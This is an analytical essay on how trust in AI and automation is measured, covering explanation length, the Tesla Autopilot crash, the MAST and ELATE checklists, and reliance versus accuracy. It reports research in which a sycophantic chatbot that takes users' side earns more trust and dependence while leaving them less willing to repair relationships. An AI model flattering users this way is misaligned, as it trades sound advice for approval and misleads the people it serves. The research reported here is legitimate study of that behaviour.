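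In this part of the study, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have been more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by guessing.

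The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the specialist answers. When they overruled a model on those questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Longer answers might impress experts less. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are also old, and the participants rated single answers instead of filling in a trust questionnaire.

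Steyvers and colleagues also found a way to make people's confidence more accurate. The probability a model assigned to its answer was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched that probability, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low one, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. So users can make good use of a relevant sign when they have one, but length was a poor sign of whether an answer was right.

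Other studies of explanations measured people's confidence in their own decisions rather than their trust in the system. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who received AI explanations or retrieved evidence had an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when their judgements were wrong. People without this help had low confidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The match was closer for decisions about census records than for decisions about students.

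Flattery is a more worrying case, because it can raise trust while making advice worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

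Everyone then rated the AI on the ten items listed in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025). Four concern performance, such as whether the AI "is dependable", and six concern morals, such as whether it "has integrity". The researchers call the results performance trust and moral trust, but all ten items describe the AI, so they measure perceived trustworthiness.

In these two experiments, people rated the AI that took their side 6–8% higher for performance and 6–9% higher for morals, about half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Yet it left them less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones.

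There was no neutral AI for comparison, so criticism may have lowered the scores as much as flattery raised them. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot was told to condemn people whatever they had done, so it did not necessarily give better advice. That experiment shows ratings depended on whose side the chatbot took. The imagined disputes are better evidence that trust can rise as advice gets worse, at least if the forum's verdicts were right. The effect was modest, though. By comparison, McGrath and colleagues produced differences of at least 1.6 points, on a scale from 1 to 7, by telling people about a system's failures.

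In their remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues told 801 people either that a reply came from another person or that it came from an AI. Those who believed that a person had written the reply rated its source about half a point higher for performance and a full point higher for morals. Both groups read the same replies, all written by AI, so the text can't explain these differences.

Earlier research suggested that making a machine seem human raises trust in it. Schlicker and colleagues cite a human manner as an example of an irrelevant sign, since a designer can add one to any system, however badly it works. But the effect may be weaker in written advice. When Cheng and colleagues compared a warm, informal style with a neutral one, the style alone made no significant difference to either kind of trust.

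### A driver who praised his car

Participants in experiments like these risk little, but Joshua Brown had much more at stake when he relied on Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. According to The New York Times' *Joshua Brown, Who Died in Self-Driving Accident, Tested Limits of His Tesla* (2016), he drove his Model S more than 45,000 miles in his first nine months with it. In April 2016 he credited Autopilot with saving him from a truck that had swerved into his lane. AP's *Tesla driver killed in crash while using car's 'Autopilot'* (2016) quotes him calling the car "hands down the best car I have ever owned". On 7 May, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned across his path, and Brown died when his car went under its trailer at 74 mph.

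The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists the crash as incident 52 and classes it under "Overreliance and unsafe use". One set of reports is listed there under a title that describes Brown as watching a film. That claim came from the truck driver, who said he had heard the film but not seen it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no evidence that Brown had been using any of his electronic devices, though his phone and one laptop were too damaged to give conclusive results.

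The classification is better founded. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB concluded that the truck driver failed to give way and that Brown did not react because he relied too heavily on the automation. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip and did not detect his hands on the wheel for all but 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel. Brown did not brake before the collision, although the NTSB found that he could have seen the truck in time.

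Tesla had not designed the system to detect vehicles crossing the car's path. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use the system's steering function only on controlled-access highways, but the car allowed Brown to use it on other roads. The NTSB considered this design a contributing cause.

Brown had far more experience with Autopilot than most participants in trust studies have with the systems they rate, but thousands of miles behind other vehicles on a motorway gave him little evidence of what the car would do when a truck crossed its path. The incident he had praised a month earlier was also poor evidence, because that truck had been travelling in the same direction as his car.

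His praise is not a questionnaire score, though, and the NTSB inferred overreliance from his actions, not from what he had said about the car. He had also filmed situations that the car handled badly, and a former classmate told The New York Times that he knew all its limitations. He may have known that Autopilot could miss a crossing truck and let his attention wander anyway. The case therefore does not prove that too much trust killed him, but it does show that an expert and enthusiastic user can think highly of a system that is unsafe for the way he uses it.

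### When a trusted system passes for a trustworthy one

Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a property of the system and for a user's perception of it, as *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* points out. A study that calls a new interface "more trustworthy" may mean that people make fewer mistakes with it or only that they rate it more highly, and a trust questionnaire can support only the second claim.

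The OECD confuses users' trust with a system's trustworthiness when it lists the Human-Computer Trust Scale in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, because the scale measures only users' impressions of a product. The designer who wanted a low-scoring voice-controlled speaker to give more visual cues of its trustworthiness may have made the same mistake.

Raising trust can still be a sensible goal. If a hospital's doctors ignore a sound diagnostic system, a clearer screen that persuades them to use it may help patients. But the hospital has to know the system is sound before it can count a higher trust score as an improvement.

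### How much a high score is worth

How strongly a high score suggests that a system is sound depends on how often unsound systems get high scores too. Suppose an airport authority is choosing among 100 candidate systems, of which 30 are sound. Officers try them all and fill in a questionnaire, and 80% of the sound systems, or 24, get high scores. If half of the 70 unsound systems also get high scores, that adds another 35. The probability that a high scorer is sound is then

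$$\frac{24}{24+35} \approx 41\%$$

This is better than the 30% the authority would get by choosing at random, but a high scorer is still more likely to be unsound than sound. If only 10% of the unsound systems get high scores, or 7 of them, the probability becomes

$$\frac{24}{24+7} \approx 77\%$$

The table also gives the chance that a low scorer is sound.

| Unsound systems that score high | Chance that a high scorer is sound | Chance that a low scorer is sound |
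|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, unsound systems score high as often as sound ones, so the authority learns nothing from the scores. In the middle row, a low score is still useful because it halves the chance that a system is sound. Sceptics go too far if they dismiss every score just because trust is an attitude.

The same questionnaire can belong in different rows for different faults. If unsound systems keep freezing or turning away the wrong people, officers will notice and few of these systems will score high, so a high score would be good evidence that a system does not freeze. If the fault is that a vendor can copy passengers' images, unsound systems may score as high as sound ones, and a high score would then be no evidence that the images are safe.

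Designing systems to score well can also make the score less informative. Suppose vendors learn that officers like confident explanations and a polished screen, and the vendors of unsound systems add both. If the share of unsound systems with high scores rises from 50% to 80%, the chance that a high scorer is sound falls from 41% to 30%, even though no system has become worse. The authority would need independent tests of the systems, including some that officers rated highly, to find out which row applies.

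## The case for checklists made for designers

Advocates of design checklists want to help design teams while they are still deciding what to build. Even when an airport authority rejects an unsound system, somebody still has to design a sound one. The team whose prototype scored 4.2 out of 7 had to find out by other means what officers disliked about it.

General principles are of little use at that stage. Dorton and Stanley (2023), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, ask what a software team would do differently if told to make its AI "fair and governable". Two engineers could agree with the instruction and build different things. Salehi and colleagues also point to the hundreds of decisions that guidelines leave open.

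Developers can also answer questions that users can't, such as whose faces they used to train the software. If they have to look this up to complete a checklist, they may discover, before the unit reaches an airport, that they trained it on too few older people's faces.

### Standards borrowed from intelligence analysts

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) takes its criteria from rules for human analysts in the US intelligence agencies. According to the Belfer Center (2024), Congress passed a law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. ODNI replaced it with a new version in 2015.

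The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine "tradecraft standards" for analysts' reports. Some parts are precise. For example, an analyst who calls an event "likely" must mean that its probability is between 55% and 80%. Others, such as the standard on clear and logical argument, leave more to judgement. Agencies also use the standards to rate finished reports. Critics of this practice include Van Gelder (2019), who asks in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, among other things, whether the rating method is efficient and how it treats expertise.

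In 2019 a team from government and industry adapted the nine standards for AI. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, give the example of a system that sorts and summarizes documents for an analyst. The system does part of the analyst's work, so they propose judging it by similar standards. Each criterion gets a rating of 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent).

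Salehi and colleagues later applied MAST to Facewise, a face-matching system they built for an experiment. Facewise is a decision support system, so it makes a recommendation and the officer decides. The table shows what each standard requires of an analyst and which feature the researchers gave Facewise to meet it.

| Criterion | What an analyst's report should do | Feature in Facewise |
|---|---|---|
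| Sourcing | Describe the quality of its sources and methods | Details of whose photographs trained the software |
| Uncertainty | Explain how uncertain its main judgements are, and why | A confidence score for each match, with an alert when it is low |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Alerts about expired or altered documents |
| Analysis of alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Probabilities that the faces are the same and that they are different |
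| Customer relevance | Give readers useful information and its implications | Further details on request, and alerts about travellers who may need extra screening |
| Logical argumentation | Support its judgements with coherent reasoning | An explanation of how the software reaches a recommendation |
| Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgements | A record of how far the officer and the system have agreed |
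| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements possible | The confidence score again, with test results |
| Visualization | Use clear and relevant visual information | Highlighting of the facial features that mattered most |

Some of these translations are loose. In the directive, "distinguishing" means telling readers which statements are facts and which are the analyst's assumptions. In Facewise, it means spotting an expired passport, which is useful but has little to do with the original standard. The two probabilities that count as an analysis of alternatives come from the same calculation as the confidence score, so the officer learns nothing new from them.

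Blasch and colleagues illustrate MAST with rough scorecards for three existing intelligence tools. One tool, which links chat messages to moving objects in video, gets 0 for analysis of alternatives. They consider this acceptable because its users work in real time and cannot stop to weigh options. Another, WATCHMAN, searches several years of documents and gets 3 on seven criteria and 2 on the other two. The ratings add up to 25 out of 27 for WATCHMAN and 17 for the video tool. But a buyer who compared only the totals would miss that the video tool has the higher rating for accuracy, which may be the criterion that matters most.

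Blasch and colleagues let users decide what level is good enough. They also warn that making a system more transparent can make it slower, more expensive and more complicated to use.

### From a target rating to a feature

A poor rating for uncertainty shows a team that its system communicates uncertainty badly, but not what to put on the screen. Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, present a method for getting from such a rating to a design, with nine steps and a preliminary one. They used it to build READIT, a program that groups and summarizes documents for intelligence analysts. They made a high-MAST version, meant to be "excellent" on every criterion, and a low-MAST version, meant to be only "fair".

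In the preliminary step, the team talks to future users and others with a stake in the work, and chooses a task for the AI. READIT's first task was to find and summarize social media posts about possible security threats. In step 1, the team decides what the system must do and how many errors are tolerable.

Step 2 sets a target rating for each MAST criterion. For uncertainty, the target was 3 in the high-MAST version and 1 in the low-MAST version. In step 3, the team thinks of features that would earn these ratings. To earn a 3, READIT would have to show how accurate its summary was, what made the summary uncertain and what further data would reduce the uncertainty. The team proposed a "Diagnostics" feature that pointed out problems in the posts, and an alert that suggested making a different summary when the problems were serious.

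In step 4, the team combines the features into mock-ups of the whole system, and in step 5 it asks outsiders to rate them. Forty-three people recruited online watched a demonstration of one of the two versions. They rated the high-MAST version significantly higher on eight of the nine criteria, including uncertainty.

In Step 6, designers decide whether to build, revise or drop the design. READIT's ratings were good, but the team had to redesign it because they had no suitable collection of posts to run it on. They switched to a ready-made set of fictitious news reports with clues to a terrorist plot. The new high-MAST version conveyed uncertainty with two kinds of score, one for how strongly a keyword was associated with a group of documents and one for how similar two groups were.

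The team then built working prototypes (step 7), had analysts use and rate them (step 8), and decided whether more work was needed (step 9). On a scale that now ran from 1 to 4, analysts gave the high-MAST version 2.91 for uncertainty and the low-MAST version 2.42, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is unsurprising because neither score measures how likely a summary is to be wrong. Two groups of documents can be very similar and both have misleading summaries. The team had matched a feature to the criterion, but the feature did much less than the original plan required. Cohen and colleagues concluded that READIT had met its MAST goals, although its high-MAST version averaged about 3.1 out of 4 ("good") across the nine criteria and the target had been "excellent".

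With this method, a team that gets a low rating for uncertainty can look up which features were supposed to raise it and start with those. The Jian scale doesn't provide a list like this for a low rating on "The system is dependable".

Cohen and colleagues also tried to work out which features affected trust most. For example, they estimated that a standard increase in the ratings linked to READIT's "About" page was associated with a rise of 0.68 points in trust in the system's purpose. But nobody had rated the page itself. The researchers used ratings of the criteria they had assigned to it, and 12 of the 23 analysts had used the version without the page, so a designer could not conclude from this figure that the page was worth keeping.

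### The experiment with officers and analysts

Salehi and colleagues tested both systems on people who do this kind of work, randomly assigning each person to a high-MAST or a low-MAST version.

For Facewise, 146 airport security officers in Arizona, Nevada and California compared 80 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs were easy, and the other half were hard, mostly pictures of siblings. Each officer first made her own decision, then saw the system's recommendation and could change her mind. Both versions used the same algorithm, which was right more than 95% of the time on the easy pairs and about 60% of the time on the hard ones.

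For READIT, 23 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to uncover the plot and write a 250-word report. Four researchers graded the reports against the correct solution.

The table gives the average results. A *p* below 0.05 is the usual standard for a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | *p* | READIT, high | READIT, low | *p* |
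|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | < 0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Jian scale (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Chancey and colleagues' trust questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Credibility of the results (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.23 | 0.712 | 5.39 | 4.44 | 0.033 |
| Accuracy (Facewise) or report quality (READIT) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.097 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

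Officers trusted the high-MAST version of Facewise more on the Jian scale, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. The extra features may still have improved accuracy, since the spread of the results means the true gain could plausibly be anything from about zero to four percentage points. Officers took 13.3 seconds per pair with the features instead of 11.3, which would add ten minutes a day for an officer who checks 300 travellers.

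The accuracy figures look worse next to the algorithm's own. With half the pairs easy and half hard, the algorithm alone would have been right about

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.60}{2} \approx 78\%$$

of the time. Officers who had its help were right 77% or 75% of the time, so on average neither group did better than the algorithm would have done without them. A better design might have helped officers to recognize the cases in which the algorithm was wrong, and this was one purpose of the confidence score.

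The READIT results are harder to interpret because only 11 analysts used one version and 12 the other. The two groups' trust differed by more than the officers' did, but the difference was significant only on the part of Chancey and colleagues' questionnaire about purpose. Analysts with the low-MAST version wrote slightly better reports on average, but with so few people this could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show whether the features helped or hindered them.

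In a 2024 paper, Cohen, Mancenido, Grimm and Chiou analysed the face-matching task more closely, using several behavioural measures to study the calibration of trust. According to *PADTHAI-MM*, they found that how people interact with the AI helps to explain when and how features based on MAST lead to better decisions. If so, the average gain may be small because some officers made good use of the extra information while others ignored it.

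Salehi and colleagues' main evidence for MAST is that people who gave a system high MAST ratings also tended to trust it. For Facewise, the MAST total had a correlation of 0.56 with Jian scores and accounted for 31% of their variation. Ten more points on MAST went with about one more point on the Jian scale. For READIT, the correlation was 0.76. Correlations with the other trust questionnaire were slightly higher, at 0.61 for Facewise and 0.78 for READIT.

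### Whether trust scores can validate a checklist

The same people gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so a general liking for the system could have raised both. If this liking correlated at 0.75 with both MAST ratings and trust scores, and nothing else connected the two, they would still correlate at 0.75² ≈ 0.56, the value found for Facewise.

The MAST ratings contain a hint of this. Their alpha was 0.91 for both systems, which implies that the nine criteria correlated with each other at about 0.53 on average. A designer would want them to be more independent, because a system can have excellent charts and terrible sources. But the researchers had added or removed features for all nine criteria together, so the ratings should have correlated to some extent. People also found the high-MAST versions no easier to use than the low-MAST ones, which is evidence against a mere halo effect,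 because a better overall impression would probably have raised the ease-of-use ratings too.

A more serious problem is that each MAST question came with a description of what the person's version of Facewise had or lacked. Before rating it on sourcing, officers with the low-MAST version read that it "does not include the name of image sources". If they answered the questionnaires in the order the paper lists them, they read nine such descriptions before rating their trust.

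Officers in the high-MAST group rated Facewise 2.82 out of 4 for accuracy and those in the low-MAST group rated it 2.42, a significant difference, although both versions ran the same algorithm. The two groups hardly differed on the separate questions about credibility, which included how accurate the results appeared to be. The officers seem to have rated how much Facewise told them about its accuracy rather than how accurate it was.

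The experiment also compared a full version of each system with one that the same researchers had stripped down. A competent team that had never heard of MAST might well have included a confidence score anyway. The results therefore provide some evidence about the features but little about whether the checklist leads to better designs. Two of MAST's creators, Blasch and Sung, co-authored the study, which is another reason to want a test by outsiders.

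Even a flawless experiment of this kind would be circular. Suppose someone added a tenth criterion to MAST, on whether a vendor can copy travellers' images. An engineer could give two otherwise identical units very different ratings on it. Officers, who can't see the difference, would trust both units equally. The new criterion would have no correlation with trust, and a researcher who validated MAST against trust scores would have to count it as a failure. A criterion about attractive charts might pass easily. If researchers kept only the criteria that correlated with trust scores, their checklist would predict how much users trust a system and miss the problems that users can't see.

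Salehi and colleagues reply to a narrower charge of circularity, that a system designed to score well on MAST will naturally score well on it. They point out that independent users, not the researchers, gave the ratings, and call this an initial step that other kinds of validation should follow. The reply is reasonable because it matters that people outside the team can recognize the features, but they could recognize them just as well in a system that did not deserve their trust.

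The researchers conclude that MAST is useful for designing systems that people will perceive as trustworthy, but they warn that high ratings may not lead to better joint performance. They also say they did not check whether people's trust matched how well the systems worked. In the journal version of the study, Salehi et al. (2024) add that the connection between MAST and appropriate trust or trustworthiness "remains an open question".

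### Questions drawn from incidents

While MAST is based on a profession's standards, Dorton and Stanley of the US research organization MITRE started from cases in which people had gained or lost trust in an AI system. They collected 67 incidents: eight from their own interviews with users in defence, intelligence, aviation and healthcare, 29 from earlier research, and 30 from the AI Incident Database.

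For each incident, Dorton and Stanley asked what had affected people's trust and what the developers could have done about it. In one interview, a user complained that a new version of a system no longer displayed the raw data, which contained small signals that users had relied on to notice what the AI had missed. The researchers turned this complaint into questions for developers about which raw data users might need in order to check the AI's output, and how to make it available without cluttering the screen.

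They wrote 101 items in this way and merged those that overlapped, which left 53. Each item in the resulting checklist, called ELATE, has a short title, at least two questions and a real example. The items fall under eight headings, from users' requirements to maintenance after the system is in service.

In the proposed procedure for using ELATE, developers meet some users for 30 to 60 minutes at the beginning or end of each sprint, the short work cycle that many software teams use. They choose a heading, beginning with users' requirements, and read each question aloud. They answer with specific examples from their own system, agree on how they will know they have dealt with the issue, and record both in a shared document. They return to the same questions later, because the design will have changed.

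One item is about whether users will know when an update has changed how the system behaves. A checkpoint team that discussed it might decide to test every update on photographs of siblings and tell officers the result. Another is about how someone acting in bad faith could affect or misuse the AI. Discussing that might lead the team to find out who can extract passengers' images. Officers' trust scores could not have prompted either discussion before the unit was in use.

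Dorton and Stanley acknowledge several limits of ELATE. A team can dismiss a question as irrelevant or give a superficial answer to complete the form. ELATE also does not tell a team what to do about a risk it discovers. The two researchers agreed on the items by discussion and did not code them independently, which would have shown how often they disagreed. They also say that their incidents may not cover every kind of AI or work, but they take the large number of overlapping items as a sign that they had found most of what mattered. This is weak evidence, because more than half of the original items remained distinct. It would be more convincing if the last few incidents had added no new items.

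Dorton and Stanley included a report from the AI Incident Database only if they could say who had lost trust in which system. They made one exception, for the crash that killed Joshua Brown, who had praised his Tesla and died before he could lose trust in it. Their method therefore finds faults that somebody noticed, and is much less likely to find faults that leave users' trust intact or cases of overtrust in general.

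### Whether the aim should be trust

Dorton and Stanley say they want to help developers make AI that is "more likely to be measured as trustworthy". They focus on trust because people avoid systems they do not trust, however well the systems work, and because too much or too little trust can make people and AI perform worse together.

The second reason counts against their own wording, since a higher score may mean overtrust. A team could also raise the score without improving the system, as in the experiments with long explanations and flattering chatbots. MAST has the same weakness. Blasch and colleagues introduce it by asking what developers can do to increase an analyst's trust in the system's output, but some systems ought to be trusted less.

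ELATE's questions are better than its stated aim. One is about how to make users aware of the AI's biases, and another about whether users will know the limits of its output. Honest answers could well lower people's trust, with good reason. If the checkpoint team told officers that its software was right only 60% of the time with siblings, trust scores might fall while officers' decisions improved.

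Some researchers would drop trust as the goal. Dorton and Stanley cite Bolton's argument that people who want to improve trust often want something else, such as wider adoption, more reliance or greater safety. Dorton and Stanley reply that trust affects all of these, so a tool that focuses on trust is useful for more purposes. But the purposes can conflict, because more reliance on an unsafe system makes people less safe. A team that aims only for trust cannot tell which purpose it is serving.

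*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* gives much the same advice as Lee and See, that designers should aim for calibration. This advice fits the checkpoint better, because the team would first try to make the unit deserve trust and then help officers see where it does not.

The European Union's checklist puts more weight on the first of these tasks. An expert group set up by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in 2020, and organizations use it to assess their own systems. Its seven headings include privacy, fairness and accountability, so it covers people who never use the system but may be harmed by it, such as travellers whose images a vendor copies or loan applicants whom a bank's software wrongly refuses. MAST's nine criteria, by contrast, mostly concern the information a system gives its user. But in a self-assessment,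 the organization that built the system also supplies the answers, and it may not know about a fault or may prefer not to mention it.

The studies of MAST and ELATE do not show whether using such checklists helps teams build better systems. To find out, researchers could give 20 teams the same brief for a checkpoint unit and give a checklist to ten of them, chosen at random. Testers who did not know which teams had used it could then measure how often each unit mistook one sibling for another, try to extract passengers' images and time the queue. Officers could also rate their trust in each unit. If they trusted the checklist teams' units more, but the testers found as many faults in those units as in the others, the checklist would have produced overtrust.

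## The case for measuring reliance and performance as well

In a trial like that, officers' trust would be only one result, alongside error rates, copied images and waiting times. Some researchers would leave it out. Bolton's article *Trust is not a virtue* (2022) argues that designers should aim directly for what they want from trust, such as safety and proper use, instead of trust itself. An airport authority that wants to stop impostors can send testers to the checkpoint with borrowed passports and count how many get through. Officers' feelings about the unit affect that number only indirectly, so surveying the officers would be a roundabout way to estimate it.

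Other researchers keep the trust questionnaire but compare the answers with the system's measured quality. Both groups would test the system, and they disagree only about whether to survey its users as well.

Dorton and Stanley asked about trust because it affects adoption, reliance and safety. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adds that people who have to use a system they don't trust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, at the expense of their other work. A record of decisions would miss this, because two officers could accept exactly the same matches even if one of them finds the work much more stressful. A question about trust takes little time to ask and may reveal a problem that nobody had thought of measuring. If the authority already suspects a problem, Bolton could fairly answer that it should measure stress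 directly.

*Trusting Automation* takes a third position, which keeps trust but aims for responsive automation rather than maximal or calibrated trust. People should be able to influence the automation and resolve conflicts between its goals and theirs. At the checkpoint, officers might be able to report siblings whom the unit had confused and see its settings change. Somebody would still have to check that the new settings reduced errors.

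### How well trust scores predict reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily use it more. Managers therefore can't use trust scores as a substitute for watching people work.

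An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, lists 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their behaviour, such as switching the automation on or accepting its advice. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The 0.71 came from only six people, in one of Muir and Moray's dairy experiments. Their other experiment, also with six people, gave −0.16.

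Trust predicts stated intentions much better than behavior, as in McGrath and colleagues' scenario experiments and Razin and Feigh's pooled correlation of 0.63. But people usually report their trust and their intentions on the same form, away from the pressure of a queue. An officer may sincerely intend to double-check every doubtful match but stop doing so by the end of a long shift.

Imprecise measurement explains only a little of the weak link with behaviour. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and researchers can estimate what it would be without the error by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the record of behaviour only 0.5, the corrected figure is

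$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.22$$

which is still only about 5% of the variation. Missing results may have the opposite effect. Patton had to leave out many papers that did not report enough statistics, and one paper in the review gave a figure for a significant correlation but none for a non-significant one. If other researchers also left out weak results, the true average is below 0.15.

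Trust can affect how much each person relies on a system even when the correlation across people is low. Suppose one officer accepts 50% of the unit's matches without a second look when her trust is 4, and 70% when it is 6. A colleague accepts 70% when his trust is 3, and 90% when it is 5. Both rely on the unit more when they trust it more. But her average trust is higher than his (5 against 4) and her average acceptance is lower (60% against 80%), so a study that compared their averages would find that higher trust goes with less reliance.

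Experiments that changed the quality of the automation support this reading. In the studies that Patton found, trust and use both rose and fell with the automation's reliability, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A design team that improves its prototype and sees a large rise in trust should expect a smaller change in how officers work.

In one of Patton's own experiments, set in a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. In a later one, where people had to identify hostile ships, use also depended on how demanding they found the work. So a questionnaire meant to predict reliance should also ask officers how well they think they could do the job alone and how hard they find it.

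An officer can rely on the unit by acting when it raises an alarm or by carrying on when it raises none, and trust may relate differently to each. In a study of 98 people by Huegli and colleagues, included in Patton's table, trust correlated at −0.22 and −0.03 with following alarms, but at 0.20 and 0.13 with accepting that all was well. If the same holds at a checkpoint, officers who trust the unit more may let more people through without being any more likely to stop someone it rejects.

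Patton suggests that researchers who want a behavioural sign of trust should track how often people look at the automation. People who trusted it more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from six. People also look less when they are busy. In one experiment Patton describes, a heavier workload reduced both people's trust and the time they spent watching the automation.

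### Whether people follow the right advice

Some of the unit's advice is wrong, so knowing how often officers follow it is not enough. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice.

Suppose two officers each compare 100 pairs of photographs with the help of a unit that gives the right answer for 80 of them. Each officer follows its advice 80 times.

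| | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 pairs) | Appropriate: Officer A 76, Officer B 64 | Underreliance: Officer A 4, Officer B 16 |
| Advice wrong (20 pairs) | Overreliance: Officer A 4, Officer B 16 | Appropriate: Officer A 16, Officer B 4 |

There are only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right one. Officer A gets 76 + 16 = 92 pairs right, and Officer B gets 64 + 4 = 68. A manager who knew only how often the officers followed the advice would think they were equally good.

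Officer B might even look well calibrated, because the unit is right 80% of the time and she follows it in 80% of cases. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Patton reports that people sometimes do it with automation. It is a poor strategy for Officer B, because she follows right and wrong advice equally often. She is rejecting advice more or less at random, and she would have got 80 pairs right by following the unit every time.

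More generally, if the unit is right with probability $p$, and an officer follows a share $h$ of its right advice and a share $f$ of its wrong advice, then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = ph + (1-p)(1-f)$$

She does better than the unit alone only if she corrects more errors than she adds. This gets harder as the unit improves. In 1,000 cases, a unit that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors. If she corrects half of them but also rejects 25 of the 950 correct recommendations, or one in 38, she does no better than the unit alone. This may be why people so often make an accurate system worse. Patton cites several experiments in which people and automation together were less accurate than the automation alone. The officers who used Facewise did no better on average than its algorithm would have done alone.

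Agreement with the advice also doesn't show that the advice had any effect. Officer B may have mistaken some of the siblings for the same person before she saw the recommendation. Researchers can check this by asking for a decision before they show the advice, as in the Facewise experiment. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in stages.

This method may change the behaviour it measures. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less often when they have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. At a real checkpoint, an officer may see the unit's verdict before she looks at the traveller's face, so an experiment that has her decide first could make her seem more careful than she is at work.

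The definition of appropriate reliance also has a problem. Suppose a novice is right 60% of the time on her own and a unit is right 95% of the time, but she cannot tell when it is wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying, and in the table, every error the unit made would count as overreliance. Yet the fault lies with the design, which gives her no sign of which cases are doubtful. Telling her to rely on the unit less would only make her decisions worse.

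Designers have not yet found a reliable way to provide such signs. In the reviewed studies, attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven cases, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so the results may not apply well to experienced officers.

### From a trust score to an estimate of accuracy

The two-by-two table does not require a trust score. Researchers who want to compare a trust score with an accuracy rate have to convert one into the other, and the result depends on how they do it. Suppose an officer gives a unit an average score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while calculating how far the score is from the bottom of the scale to the top gives (5 − 1)/6, or 67%. If the unit is right 69% of the time, her trust appears 2 percentage points too high by the first method and 2 points too low by the second.

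*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* converted people's final trust scores, which averaged 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with measures of the AI's performance. The converted average was 0.73. Dividing the scores by 5 instead would have given an average of 0.78, and the AI's performance would have had to be five percentage points higher to match it.

No formula can convert a trust score into an accuracy rate, because the points on the scale don't stand for percentages. An officer who marks 7 for "The system is dependable" is not predicting that it will never make an error, and her answer to "The system has integrity" concerns something that an accuracy rate doesn't measure.

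A better question would be "Out of 100 pairs of photographs of siblings, how many will the unit judge correctly?" The answer is on the same scale as a test result, so a researcher can subtract one from the other. The question covers only one part of perceived trustworthiness, so it can't replace a trust questionnaire, but unlike a trust score, its answer can be right or wrong.

The question has to name the kind of case. Suppose a unit is right about 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and an officer who sees equal numbers of each expects it to be right about 85% of both. Her errors are

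$$\text{easy: } 85 - 95 = -10 \qquad \text{hard: } 85 - 60 = +25 \qquad \text{average: } \frac{-10 + 25}{2} = +7.5$$

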